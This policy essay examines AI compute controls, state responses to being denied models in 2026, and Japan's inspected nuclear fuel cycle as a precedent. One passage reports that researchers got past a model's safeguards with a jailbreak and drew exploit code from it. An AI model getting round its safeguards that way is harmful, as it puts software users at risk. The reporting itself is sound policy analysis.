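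These delays are for a state that gets no more chips. If its compute also grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, in line with world capacity, it would close a tenfold gap in about nine months at the central estimate. All these figures assume that better methods reach the state as fast as everyone else. Secrecy would lengthen the delay, and Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest that a state with very little compute would wait longer still.

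The effect of cheaper training on chip controls depends on which danger people fear. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, withholding chips only delays when more states can produce it. If the danger is having the most advanced model, the controls remain more effective, because the leaders also benefit from better algorithms and still have more chips. Supporters of chip controls often have the second danger in mind, whereas a compute limit meant to stop anyone from building a particular kind of system is aimed mainly at the first.

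Delay can still be useful. Scher and Thiergart note that if strong export controls and very strong security around model weights preserved the American lead, the United States could control frontier development through domestic law, at least in the short term. A year or two might be enough to develop better inspection methods or negotiate an agreement. But delay helps only if governments use the time, and cheaper training would meanwhile make every existing cluster more capable.

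Some chips also get past export controls. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Every additional country that imports chips for a national cluster is another possible smuggling route unless someone counts the chips after they arrive.

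## What states do when access is denied

Withholding chips delays a state's AI development, but the state may respond by refusing to join the agreement that excludes it, building its own clusters where inspectors can't go, or buying from a supplier who sets no conditions. Any of these responses could leave a compute limit weaker than it would have been if the state had owned an inspected cluster from the start.

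Suppose a state with an inspected cluster has a yearly chance p of a violation that inspectors miss. If others deny it chips, it has some chance q of getting a cluster anyway, outside inspection, and that cluster then has a yearly chance u of a violation. Denial lowers the risk only if

q × u < p

With p at 1 per cent and u at 20 per cent, denial is safer as long as q, the share of denied states that get a cluster, is below 5 per cent. If inspectors are so overstretched that p is 8 per cent, that threshold rises to 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores the size of the clusters. Defenders of denial think q is tiny because they believe hardly any state can build advanced AI without foreign help. Critics think denial raises q by giving states a reason to try.

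No compute treaty exists yet, so the closest evidence of how states react to exclusion comes from American export controls: the diffusion rule of 2025, the cut-off of two Anthropic models in June 2026, and the long-running restrictions on chips for China. The United States imposed all of these alone, and states might react less strongly to a denial under rules they had helped to write.

### The diffusion rule of 2025

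In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the diffusion rule. It sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea | Nearly unrestricted |
| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100s per country from 2025 to 2027, with exceptions |
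| 3 | Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia | Almost none |

The middle tier had generous exceptions. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards the cap, and a government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its cap to 100,000. Approved cloud companies could exceed the cap if they met American security standards and kept most of their computing power in Tier 1.

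Even the basic cap was high enough to allow a frontier-scale training run. At the speed assumed for long runs, 50,000 H100s in a single cluster reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days. The rule would still have limited how many large clusters a Tier 2 country could have. The security conditions came closer to verified national capability, since a state could get more chips by accepting them, but the US government alone wrote the conditions and decided who had met them.

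Two European commissioners objected to the rule on the day it was announced. According to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), the rule divided a single market by putting western Europe in Tier 1 and much of eastern Europe in Tier 2. Most of the requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The Commerce Department cited harm to relations with dozens of countries that the rule treated as second-tier as one reason.

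No country ever reached a cap, so the episode is better evidence of what governments said than of what they would have done. The European Commission announced a large AI investment plan within a month of the rule, but competition with the American Stargate project would explain that plan at least as well as the rule does. Stargate, also announced in January, promised $500 billion for data centres.

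### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

Foreign governments had only just begun to get access to models of this class. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the EU negotiated access for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in early June. This was about two months after Anthropic first shared Mythos with American organisations, according to AI Frontiers.

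The US government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June and took effect at once. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

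The letter gave no details of the security concern, which arose from a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence, that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new frontier releases. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

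Anthropic then tried the demonstration on eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could reproduce it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could still get from a Chinese company.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) also records both dates. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. It also promised the US government early access to new models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The commerce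 secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

Those commitments were made to the US government, and none of them entitled a foreign government to notice or a hearing before another cut-off. Foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5 after the American members had regained access. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, a restriction it later removed.

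It is unclear whether Washington meant to exclude allies. According to AI Frontiers, the government may have wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls because they were the available tool. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, agrees and describes the allies' loss of access as collateral damage from a domestic decision. For a state deciding whether to rely on hosted models, such an unintended loss is arguably worse than deliberate exclusion, because good relations with the host would not have prevented it.

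### Which programmes followed

Politicians in several countries drew the same lesson within days. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that other people could unplug infrastructure under their control, as Nolan reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026). Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called AI capability the central question for national defence. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German MEP, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

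Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). In India, people proposed an annual fund of 500 billion rupees, about $5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

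Much of what governments could point to as their answer was already under way.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The European Commission announces InvestAI, which includes AI "gigafactories" |
| Earlier in 2026 | India selects 12 companies to build national models |
| 24 April 2026 | Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha announce an alliance |
| 3 June 2026 | The Commission publishes its Technological Sovereignty Package |
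| 4 June 2026 | Canada launches its "AI for All" strategy |
| **12 June 2026** | **The United States bars foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5** |
| Early July 2026 | India's IT ministry is building its own means of testing critical software |
| July 2026 | The Commission publishes an action plan on cybersecurity and AI |
| 30 July 2026 | The Commission opens the tender for up to seven gigafactories |

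Some moves towards sovereign AI predate the cut-off. The AI developers Cohere and Aleph Alpha formed their alliance seven weeks before it. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, attributes the opening for such companies to a broader distrust of Washington since President Trump's re-election. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Securing Canada’s Global AI Advantage* (2026), a briefing note for Canada's AI minister dated 8 June, already refers to a "sovereign AI foundation". The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* puts the strategy behind that foundation at $2.3 billion. India had also already chosen 12 companies, in what Outlook Business describes as the country's biggest push towards its own language models.

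The gigafactory tender opened after the cut-off, but with less public money than originally planned. In February 2025 the Commission spoke of 20 billion euros for the gigafactories. The tender offers up to 10 billion in EU and national funds and is meant to attract at least 20 billion from private investors. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the public commitment fell over those 18 months. The tender gives no evidence that the June shock made European governments more willing to pay.

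Japan's main new project, which Brookings described as recent in September 2026, is Noetra, a consortium with 44 investors that the state's industrial research agency selected to build models for robots and factories. Noetra is unlikely to be a response to the cut-off, because its planned cluster will use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips and so remain exposed to American export controls. Japan had also been paying for national AI computing for years, as *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes.

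Noetra still matters to a compute regime. Even if each of its Rubin chips did only as much work as a Blackwell, the previous generation, the cluster would equal about 60,000 H100s and could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in roughly seven weeks. That is well above the 32,000 H100s needed to complete such a run within 90 days, and Japan would have built this national cluster with American chips, without having been denied access.

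Two of the July steps look more like real responses, though neither creates a training cluster. Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, reported that India's IT ministry was building its own capability to test critical software and cybersecurity systems instead of waiting for Mythos 5. The EU's action plan seeks structured mechanisms for secure access to advanced models, so it aims for more dependable access, not independence.

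Six months is a short time in which to judge how states have responded, because one that decided in June 2026 to build a large cluster would still be debating sites and budgets. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford FSI and Carnegie, finds that control over AI has gone from a niche concern to a priority shared by many states. But the cut-off probably did more to build political support for existing programmes than to start new ones.

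### Whether excluded states stay out of agreements

After the cut-off, allies sought more rules and a say in them rather than leaving American-led agreements. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure, although France had at first opposed joining. Japan and South Korea were already members, and Brookings counts 24 signatories. In September Germany, Canada and Australia signed the joint call that the Dutch government published.

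The United States also tried to reassure India while the controls that had abruptly denied it access to AI were still in force. OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026) lists a report of 25 June that the United States would not abruptly deny India access.

Pax Silica requires much less of its members than a compute treaty would. It does not cap training or require inspections, and members get help with supplies. A government's willingness to sign it is weak evidence of whether it would accept limits on its own clusters two weeks after losing access to someone else's models.

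States can also now join a rival organisation. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Kazakhstan, which has also signed Pax Silica. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, first reported by Reuters in August, that would bar Pax Silica members from belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. If Washington enforced such a rule, states would have to choose between the two groups, and a compute regime that needed both the United States and China would start with its potential members already divided into opposing blocs.

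### Suppliers who ask for no conditions

The Next Web reports that some Indians responded to the cut-off by calling for wider use of open-source and Chinese models. AI Frontiers says European companies already often prefer cheaper Chinese models, because they buy for a particular job and do not need the top-ranked model. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, finds a similar pattern among African developers, who choose models based on cost, access and agency.

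Most of this switching is commercial, and price accounts for much of it. The cut-off gave users another reason to switch, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after a user has downloaded it. The German Marshall Fund says that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, though they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. It also says that American controls cannot restrict the supply of these models.

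A state that runs a Chinese model harms a safety regime indirectly, since running the model does not break a compute limit. The host country can no longer trade access for restraint, because the state can get a model nearly as good for free. The state can also train that model further on whatever chips it has.

Chips are harder to replace than models. A state that wants a large training cluster without American conditions needs another source of advanced chips, and China is the only serious candidate. How much China could supply depends on how US export controls have affected its own chip industry.

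### Did chip controls slow China or speed it up?

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times since. The restrictions have reduced China's computing power. Epoch's estimates of China's share of chips and of computing power imply that the average chip there is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

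Domestic chip production has not closed the gap. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis later gave a much higher figure, which included chips made from stockpiled foreign parts. Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's H100s, so 200,000 of them would provide slightly less computing power than the average site among the world's 60 or so largest. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's.

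Evidence also suggests that the controls pushed China to build its own chips. The third round of its national chip fund, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two together. In April 2026 Fortune reported that DeepSeek's newest model had "full support" from Huawei's chips, though this may mean only that the model runs on them. The clearest sign came in 2025, when the United States imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and then reversed the decision. The renewed offer did not restore China's earlier dependence, because China had decided that American supply was unreliable and its regulators urged companies not to buy the chip.

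China wanted its own chip industry well before the 2022 controls. It set up the chip fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its industrial plan in 2015. Nobody can know how fast the industry would have grown without the controls. On the best reading of the evidence, they have held back the quantity and quality of China's chips for at least four years, while adding urgency and money to the existing programme. They have not kept its models far behind. In June 2026, AI Frontiers put open-source alternatives only months behind the American leaders.

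American policy reflects both effects. Leicht says the United States hesitates to restrict chip exports to China partly because it fears making China self-sufficient, and partly because Nvidia wants the sales. Leicht adds the United States might therefore end up selling chips to China while refusing them to an alliance of friendly countries.

The growth of a separate chip industry matters to a compute regime even if the industry's chips are worse. Exporters can count the chips they sell to China and threaten to stop selling them. They cannot do either with chips made in China, so inspectors would have to count those inside the country, with its consent.

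### Few states can build everything, but many can build enough

The usual reply is that most states have no alternative. Tanner and colleagues divide AI into layers, from minerals and energy through chips, networks and data to models and applications. They conclude that almost no country can control every layer, because a few firms and countries dominate at least one layer that everyone needs. A government that is denied access can announce a national programme, but it will still buy its chips from Nvidia. On this view, q is close to zero and denial does the regime little harm.

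Tanner and colleagues say that export controls have shown governments the danger of losing essential technology and motivated them to develop their own. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which states spread their risks among several partners. They do not use their finding to defend denying access.

A state can break a compute limit without controlling every layer. It needs only enough chips for one training run, and it can buy them before the controls take effect. Brookings' September study suggests that middle powers, meaning advanced economies other than the United States and China, should protect themselves by jointly stockpiling advanced chips, supporting chipmakers in Japan and South Korea, investing in more efficient training and keeping open-weight models as a fallback. These precautions are sensible for a government that has just lost access to a service overnight, but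 they would also make a compute limit harder to enforce. A stockpile weakens the threat to cut off supply, and more efficient training allows a forbidden run on a smaller cluster.

### The case for a coalition project

A group of states might be able to build a frontier AI system that none of them could build alone. Leicht starts from the premises that the best AI systems will bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that the United States will not be a reliable supplier of them. If both hold, a state must own a frontier system or depend on those who do. The most likely members of a joint project are the EU, Canada and Australia, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. Leicht estimates that the project would cost roughly $500 billion over four years.

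| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips and their data centres | 275 to 300 |
| Payments to voters, industries and regions that the project would hurt | 80 |
| Staff, including buying out their shares in American companies | 65 |
| Parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented and requisitioned computers until the new ones are ready | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
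| Use of foreign AI agents in the first 18 months | 3 |

Leicht warns that these figures could be off by a lot. If things went well, the project might deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch.

Leicht rejects the cheaper option of a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders. If Washington withholds the best models, a follower can't see or distil them, and it lacks the AI agents that speed up the leaders' research. If Washington does share them, importing them costs less than copying them. But even a mediocre national model improves a state's position in negotiations with a supplier, as Leicht partly concedes.

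The project would also need American chips. Its members would try to deter Washington from blocking the supply by threatening to withhold the lithography machines and materials that Nvidia's suppliers depend on. Leicht calls this a "coercion shield" and considers it a highly risky bet.

No agreement to limit compute could be enforced without the coalition if it built such a project. Three million Blackwells equal roughly 7 million H100s, nearly as much computing power as all countries other than the United States and China have today. Together they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten hours. The coalition's members would be very unlikely to accept a council on which only the United States and China had a veto.

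Leicht does not expect the plan to happen, because it asks cautious governments to stake $500 billion on a speculative technology. In an interview with Reed (2026), recorded a week after the cut-off, Leicht proposed a fallback in which countries work out what will stay scarce if intelligence becomes abundant and specialise in that. Four months earlier, Leicht and Ball (2026) had argued in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers should compete on adopting frontier AI in their economies and governments.

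### When exclusion hurts most

How strongly states react to denial may depend on how much they lose. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) describes four scenarios based on the speed of frontier progress and the "frontier premium", meaning how far the leading models outperform cheap or freely downloadable ones. The scenarios are "Adopt for Advantage", "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Chokepoint World".

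When the best model is only slightly better than those available for download, a state that loses access to it can download a near equivalent. The cut-off of June 2026 came close to this case. AI Frontiers judged the short-term economic harm to Europe modest, because most tasks did not need Fable 5 and OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was still on sale. Europe's cyber defenders had more to lose. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the controls.

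In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. A few companies build systems that others cannot easily copy, because they can stop distillation and keep their methods secret. The United States stays ahead in chips and restricts its best models on security grounds. Winter-Levy sees the beginnings of this in the June order. An 18-day delay would matter much more in such a world, and exclusion for a year might leave a state permanently behind.

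An excluded state in Chokepoint World has the strongest reason to build its own frontier AI and the worst chance of succeeding, which supports the view that q would stay low. But Winter-Levy recommends that states instead find a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. This leverage is useful in nearly every scenario, especially the dangerous ones.

Some excluded states already have leverage over chip controls. Outside the United States, the firms that make these controls possible are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and users in all four lost access in June 2026. The German Marshall Fund argues that a credible export control regime for frontier AI needs such partners. A Dutch or Japanese government that had lost access to the best models could damage a compute regime more by refusing to enforce its export rules than by trying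 to train a forbidden model.

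## How Japan's fuel cycle was accepted and is inspected

Japan is the main precedent for letting a state own a sensitive technology under inspection. In 1977 the United States tried to stop Japan from reprocessing nuclear fuel, then allowed it under certain conditions. Japan is now the only state without nuclear weapons that has built both enrichment and reprocessing plants at industrial scale.

### The dispute over Tokai

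Japan has no uranium of its own, and since 1956 its policy has been to recycle what it imports, according to *Japan's Nuclear Fuel Cycle* by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. *Japan's Role as Leader for Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Goto, 2012) reports that Japan's Atomic Energy Commission found in the early 1960s that enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel would cost more at home than abroad. The government continued its research anyway, because it thought the decision also depended on the international political and economic situation.

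By early 1977 Japan had nearly finished its first reprocessing plant, a French-designed facility at Tokai, on the coast north of Tokyo. But American policy had changed. In 1974 India had tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. President Ford decided in 1976 that reprocessing should not go ahead unless the world could control the risks. On 7 April 1977 President Carter put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely, hoping that other countries would follow.

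Much of Japan's reactor fuel came from the United States, and under a 1968 agreement Japan could reprocess that fuel at Tokai only if both governments determined that safeguards there would be effective. Carter's officials wanted Tokai to switch to co-processing, which keeps the plutonium mixed with uranium so that the plant never produces pure plutonium. Japan objected to the cost and delay of rebuilding the plant.

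Japan also felt that it was being treated worse than Europe. It had signed the NPT in 1970 but ratified it only in June 1976, after securing inspection terms comparable to those of Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency. Less than a year later, the United States, its closest ally, wanted it to leave its reprocessing plant idle, although Britain and France were already running theirs. In July 1977 the American ambassador, Mike Mansfield, wrote to Washington about how the dispute could affect relations between the two countries.

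On 12 September 1977 the two governments agreed on a trial:

- Tokai could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of American-supplied fuel over two years, using its original method.
- Japan would put off building a plant to convert the plutonium solution into powder for fuel.
- Japan would test co-processing in a laboratory at the site and consider converting Tokai if the method worked.
- IAEA inspectors would have continuous access, and Tokai would help to test new safeguards equipment.

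France, Japan, the United States and the IAEA ran the equipment trials from 1978 to 1981. Tokai then adopted the results, according to the *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019) by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority.

Carter had also started a wider study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, in October 1977. His administration hoped technical experts would confirm how dangerous it was to let reprocessing spread. But Japan and Britain, which both wanted to reprocess, jointly chaired the working group on reprocessing, and the final report of February 1980 gave Washington little support. It found that changes to a plant's design could do a good deal to prevent theft, but not much to stop a government that owned the plant and had decided to build weapons. How well inspectors could watch a government and how far others trusted it therefore mattered more than the plant's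 design.

### Advance consent

For the next decade Tokai operated under temporary extensions of the 1977 deal, and each one gave the United States a chance to reopen the question. Japan wanted more certainty because its power companies were planning a far larger plant at Rokkasho, in the north of the main island. The two governments signed a new agreement in November 1987 that took effect in July 1988.

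Its main innovation was advance consent. For 30 years, Japan could reprocess American-supplied fuel at any plant on an agreed list, or send it to Britain and France for reprocessing, without asking permission each time. Japan could add new plants to the list if their safeguards followed a model that both governments had approved.

The United States kept the right to suspend its consent if the risk of proliferation rose significantly or its own national security was threatened. It could also demand the return of its nuclear material and equipment if Japan exploded a nuclear device or seriously violated its agreement with the IAEA.

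The agreement's original 30-year term ended in July 2018. Neither government gave notice, so the agreement continued automatically, but either can now end it with six months' notice. Japan therefore has much less legal certainty than it had in 1988, although Rokkasho is meant to run for decades. This gives the United States more leverage over the programme than it had during the original term.

### What Japan accepted in return

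Japan took on its obligations over several decades, partly in response to outside pressure and partly on its own initiative.

| Year | Obligation |
|---|---|
| 1955 | Domestic law limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes |
| 1977 | IAEA safeguards apply to all nuclear material in Japan |
| 1988 | The United States may suspend its consent to reprocessing and reclaim its material |
| 1994 | The government begins to publish its plutonium holdings every year |
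| 1999 | The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA more information and wider access |
| 2018 | The government promises to reduce its plutonium stockpile |

The NPT requires only the 1977 safeguards. The annual figures follow IAEA guidelines on managing plutonium, according to JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) explains that the 2018 policy also asks power companies to publish an annual plan for using their plutonium.

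Foreign suppliers have rights over much of the material. At the end of 2025 Japan had about 213 tonnes of plutonium on its territory, nearly all of it still in spent fuel. By the Nuclear Regulation Authority's figures, 150 tonnes of this, or 70 per cent, came under the agreement with the United States. Some of that plutonium also came under agreements with other suppliers, such as Canada and Australia. If Japan used its fuel cycle for weapons, it would break its promises to most of the countries that sell it uranium.

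Japan also made a technical concession. Rokkasho follows a French design, but it turns its plutonium into a powder that is half uranium, which avoids a store of pure plutonium powder. The mixture goes straight to a neighbouring plant to become mixed-oxide (MOX) reactor fuel. Mixing does little to prevent a government from making weapons, because chemists can separate the two metals again. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn the mixture into weapon parts in one to three weeks, compared with seven to ten days for plutonium metal. These estimates cover only the time needed to convert the material, and assume that the state already has a workable weapon design and the facilities to build it.

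### How inspectors check the plants

Inspection starts with declarations from the operator, who describes the plant's design, then reports every change in its nuclear material and regularly lists its stock. The Nuclear Material Control Center, a mainly state-funded foundation, compares each report with earlier ones and with those of other sites. The regulator sends the results to the IAEA through the foreign ministry. In 2025 licence-holders filed 4,958 accounting reports, three-quarters of them from users of very small amounts of material.

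Inspectors then check that the plant matches the declared design, since an undeclared pipe could carry plutonium past the measuring points. At Rokkasho they began these checks while the plant was under construction. From 1988 to 1992, Japan, the IAEA, Euratom and four other governments discussed how to safeguard large reprocessing plants, and Rokkasho's system follows their recommendations.

The next step is to measure the material that flows through the plant. Spent fuel arrives as intact assemblies, and the operator knows their plutonium content only from calculations based on the fuel's time in the reactor. After workers chop up the fuel and dissolve it in acid, they can measure the volume of the solution in a tank and sample it to find the plutonium concentration. They also measure the product and waste as they leave the plant. Rokkasho also uses near-real-time accountancy, which estimates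 the material balance repeatedly during operation so that inspectors don't have to wait for a full stocktaking.

Samples go through pneumatic tubes to an on-site laboratory that the IAEA and Japan have run together since 2005. IAEA inspectors choose the sampling points, and an automatic system guards against samples being swapped. IAEA and Japanese staff analyse the samples jointly or separately, but each side evaluates the results for itself. Analysing samples at the plant avoids the delay of shipping radioactive material abroad.

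Cameras and seals cover what happens between measurements. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container or valve, and a camera records movements in a storage area. Radiation detectors and sensors in the tanks run unattended. Some of this equipment belongs to the operator, so the IAEA authenticates the data to make sure nobody has altered them.

Inspectors also visit in person to carry out a full physical stocktaking, with smaller ones in between, and can come at short notice to check that the plant is operating as declared. At Rokkasho, the IAEA and the Japanese authorities meet every day. Japan's enrichment plants have a separate system of unannounced visits, which Japan developed with the IAEA, Euratom and five other countries.

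### How much plutonium could go missing unnoticed

Nuclear accounting compares the plutonium that should be in a plant with the amount that measurements find there. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 590 kg. Its MUF is 10 kg. That difference might be due to theft or measurement error. Even a MUF of zero could conceal a theft if a measurement error cancelled it out.

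At full capacity, Rokkasho would handle about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If the measurement uncertainty were 1 per cent, the standard the IAEA expects of reprocessing plants, the standard error of the material unaccounted for (MUF) would be 80 kg, which limits how small a loss inspectors could detect.

Inspectors have to choose how large a MUF should raise an alarm. If they accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the threshold is 1.65 standard errors, or about 132 kg. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a real loss, that loss must be another 1.65 standard errors above the threshold. The smallest loss that they can reliably detect is therefore

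(1.65 + 1.65) × 80 kg = 264 kg

The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that a state could make a bomb. By that measure, 264 kg is enough for 33 bombs. If someone took 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent.

More frequent balances make smaller losses detectable. In a month, the same plant handles about 667 kg, which gives a standard error of 6.7 kg and a detectable loss of about 22 kg. The IAEA's goal is to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within about a month, so the detectable loss is still nearly three times too large. An 8 kg loss in one month would have about a one-in-three chance of raising an alarm.

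Monthly balances also produce more false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent a month, the chance of at least one in a year is 46 per cent. To reduce the yearly chance to 5 per cent, inspectors would have to raise the monthly threshold, which would increase the detectable loss to between 28 and 29 kg.

Monthly balances are less useful against a thief who takes a little at a time. If the measurement errors are independent from month to month, they partly cancel, and inspectors can detect a yearly loss of about 76 kg by adding up twelve balances. But if the error comes from a badly calibrated instrument, it has the same sign every month, so nothing cancels and the detectable loss is again 264 kg, however often inspectors close the accounts.

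These figures are illustrative, not measurements of Rokkasho's performance, but they are close to published estimates. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote *Are IAEA Safeguards on Plutonium Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group opposed to the civil use of plutonium. Miller estimated that a plant of Rokkasho's size would have to lose nearly 250 kg a year, or about 30 significant quantities, before inspectors could be confident of detecting the loss. His assumptions were much like those used here, so the agreement mainly confirms the arithmetic. Detectable losses shrink in proportion to measurement uncertainty, so instruments that reduced the uncertainty to 0.5 per cent would halve each of them.

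Defenders of the system reply that accounting is only one layer, since a thief would also have to get the plutonium past cameras, seals and radiation detectors. This is a strong argument that a simple theft would be detected, but those devices can only reveal unexpected events, not measure how much plutonium is in the plant. They can also fail, or people can ignore them. At Britain's THORP reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities, into a sealed room. None of the plutonium left the building, but the operators didn't notice the leak for months, until April 2005.

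### Two discrepancies in Japan

Japan has had large discrepancies of its own. In 1994 it emerged that about 70 kg of plutonium, almost nine significant quantities, had built up inside a plant at Tokai that made MOX fuel. The operator explained that fine powder had stuck to equipment in its sealed glove boxes, where workers handle plutonium through built-in gloves. Inspectors could estimate the amount by measuring its radiation from outside the boxes, but even a 12 per cent error on 70 kg is more than 8 kg. The IAEA wanted better evidence, so the operator cleaned out and replaced equipment at a reported cost of about $100 million. By late 1996 the operator had reduced the unresolved amount to about 10 kg.

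The larger discrepancy was at the Tokai reprocessing plant. In January 2003 Japan announced that the plant had recovered about 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, which was 206 kg less than it should have. Three months later, officials gave this explanation:

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Went into liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decayed into americium | 29 kg |
| Stayed in the discarded metal cladding of the fuel | 12 kg |
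| Probably never existed, because reactor calculations had overestimated it | 59 kg |
| **Total** | **206 kg** |

The explanation is plausible because plutonium decays into americium, some plutonium always ends up in the waste, and calculations of what spent fuel contains are imprecise. But the final 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, and officials calculated it by subtracting what they could explain from the total. It is less than 1 per cent of the plutonium that Tokai had recovered, so a small, persistent measurement error could account for all of it. From the accounts alone, no one could have distinguished such an error from a slow diversion over 25 years.

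The IAEA did not conclude that Japan had diverted anything in either case. For 2003, the year of the Tokai announcement, it concluded for the first time that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. It based that conclusion on all the information it had, including evidence from outside the declared plants.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Accounting at declared plants can't reveal a secret one. The IAEA learned this in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found a weapons programme that the government had hidden from them for years. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards. In 1999 Japan became the first country with nuclear power reactors to bring such an agreement into force.

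Under the Protocol, a state also declares activities that involve no nuclear material, such as fuel-cycle research and exports of specialised equipment. The IAEA compares these declarations with satellite images, trade data and other sources. It can then ask for "complementary access" to a location, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if inspectors are already on the site. Inspectors can take swabs, and laboratories can identify traces of nuclear work in them even after a clean-up.

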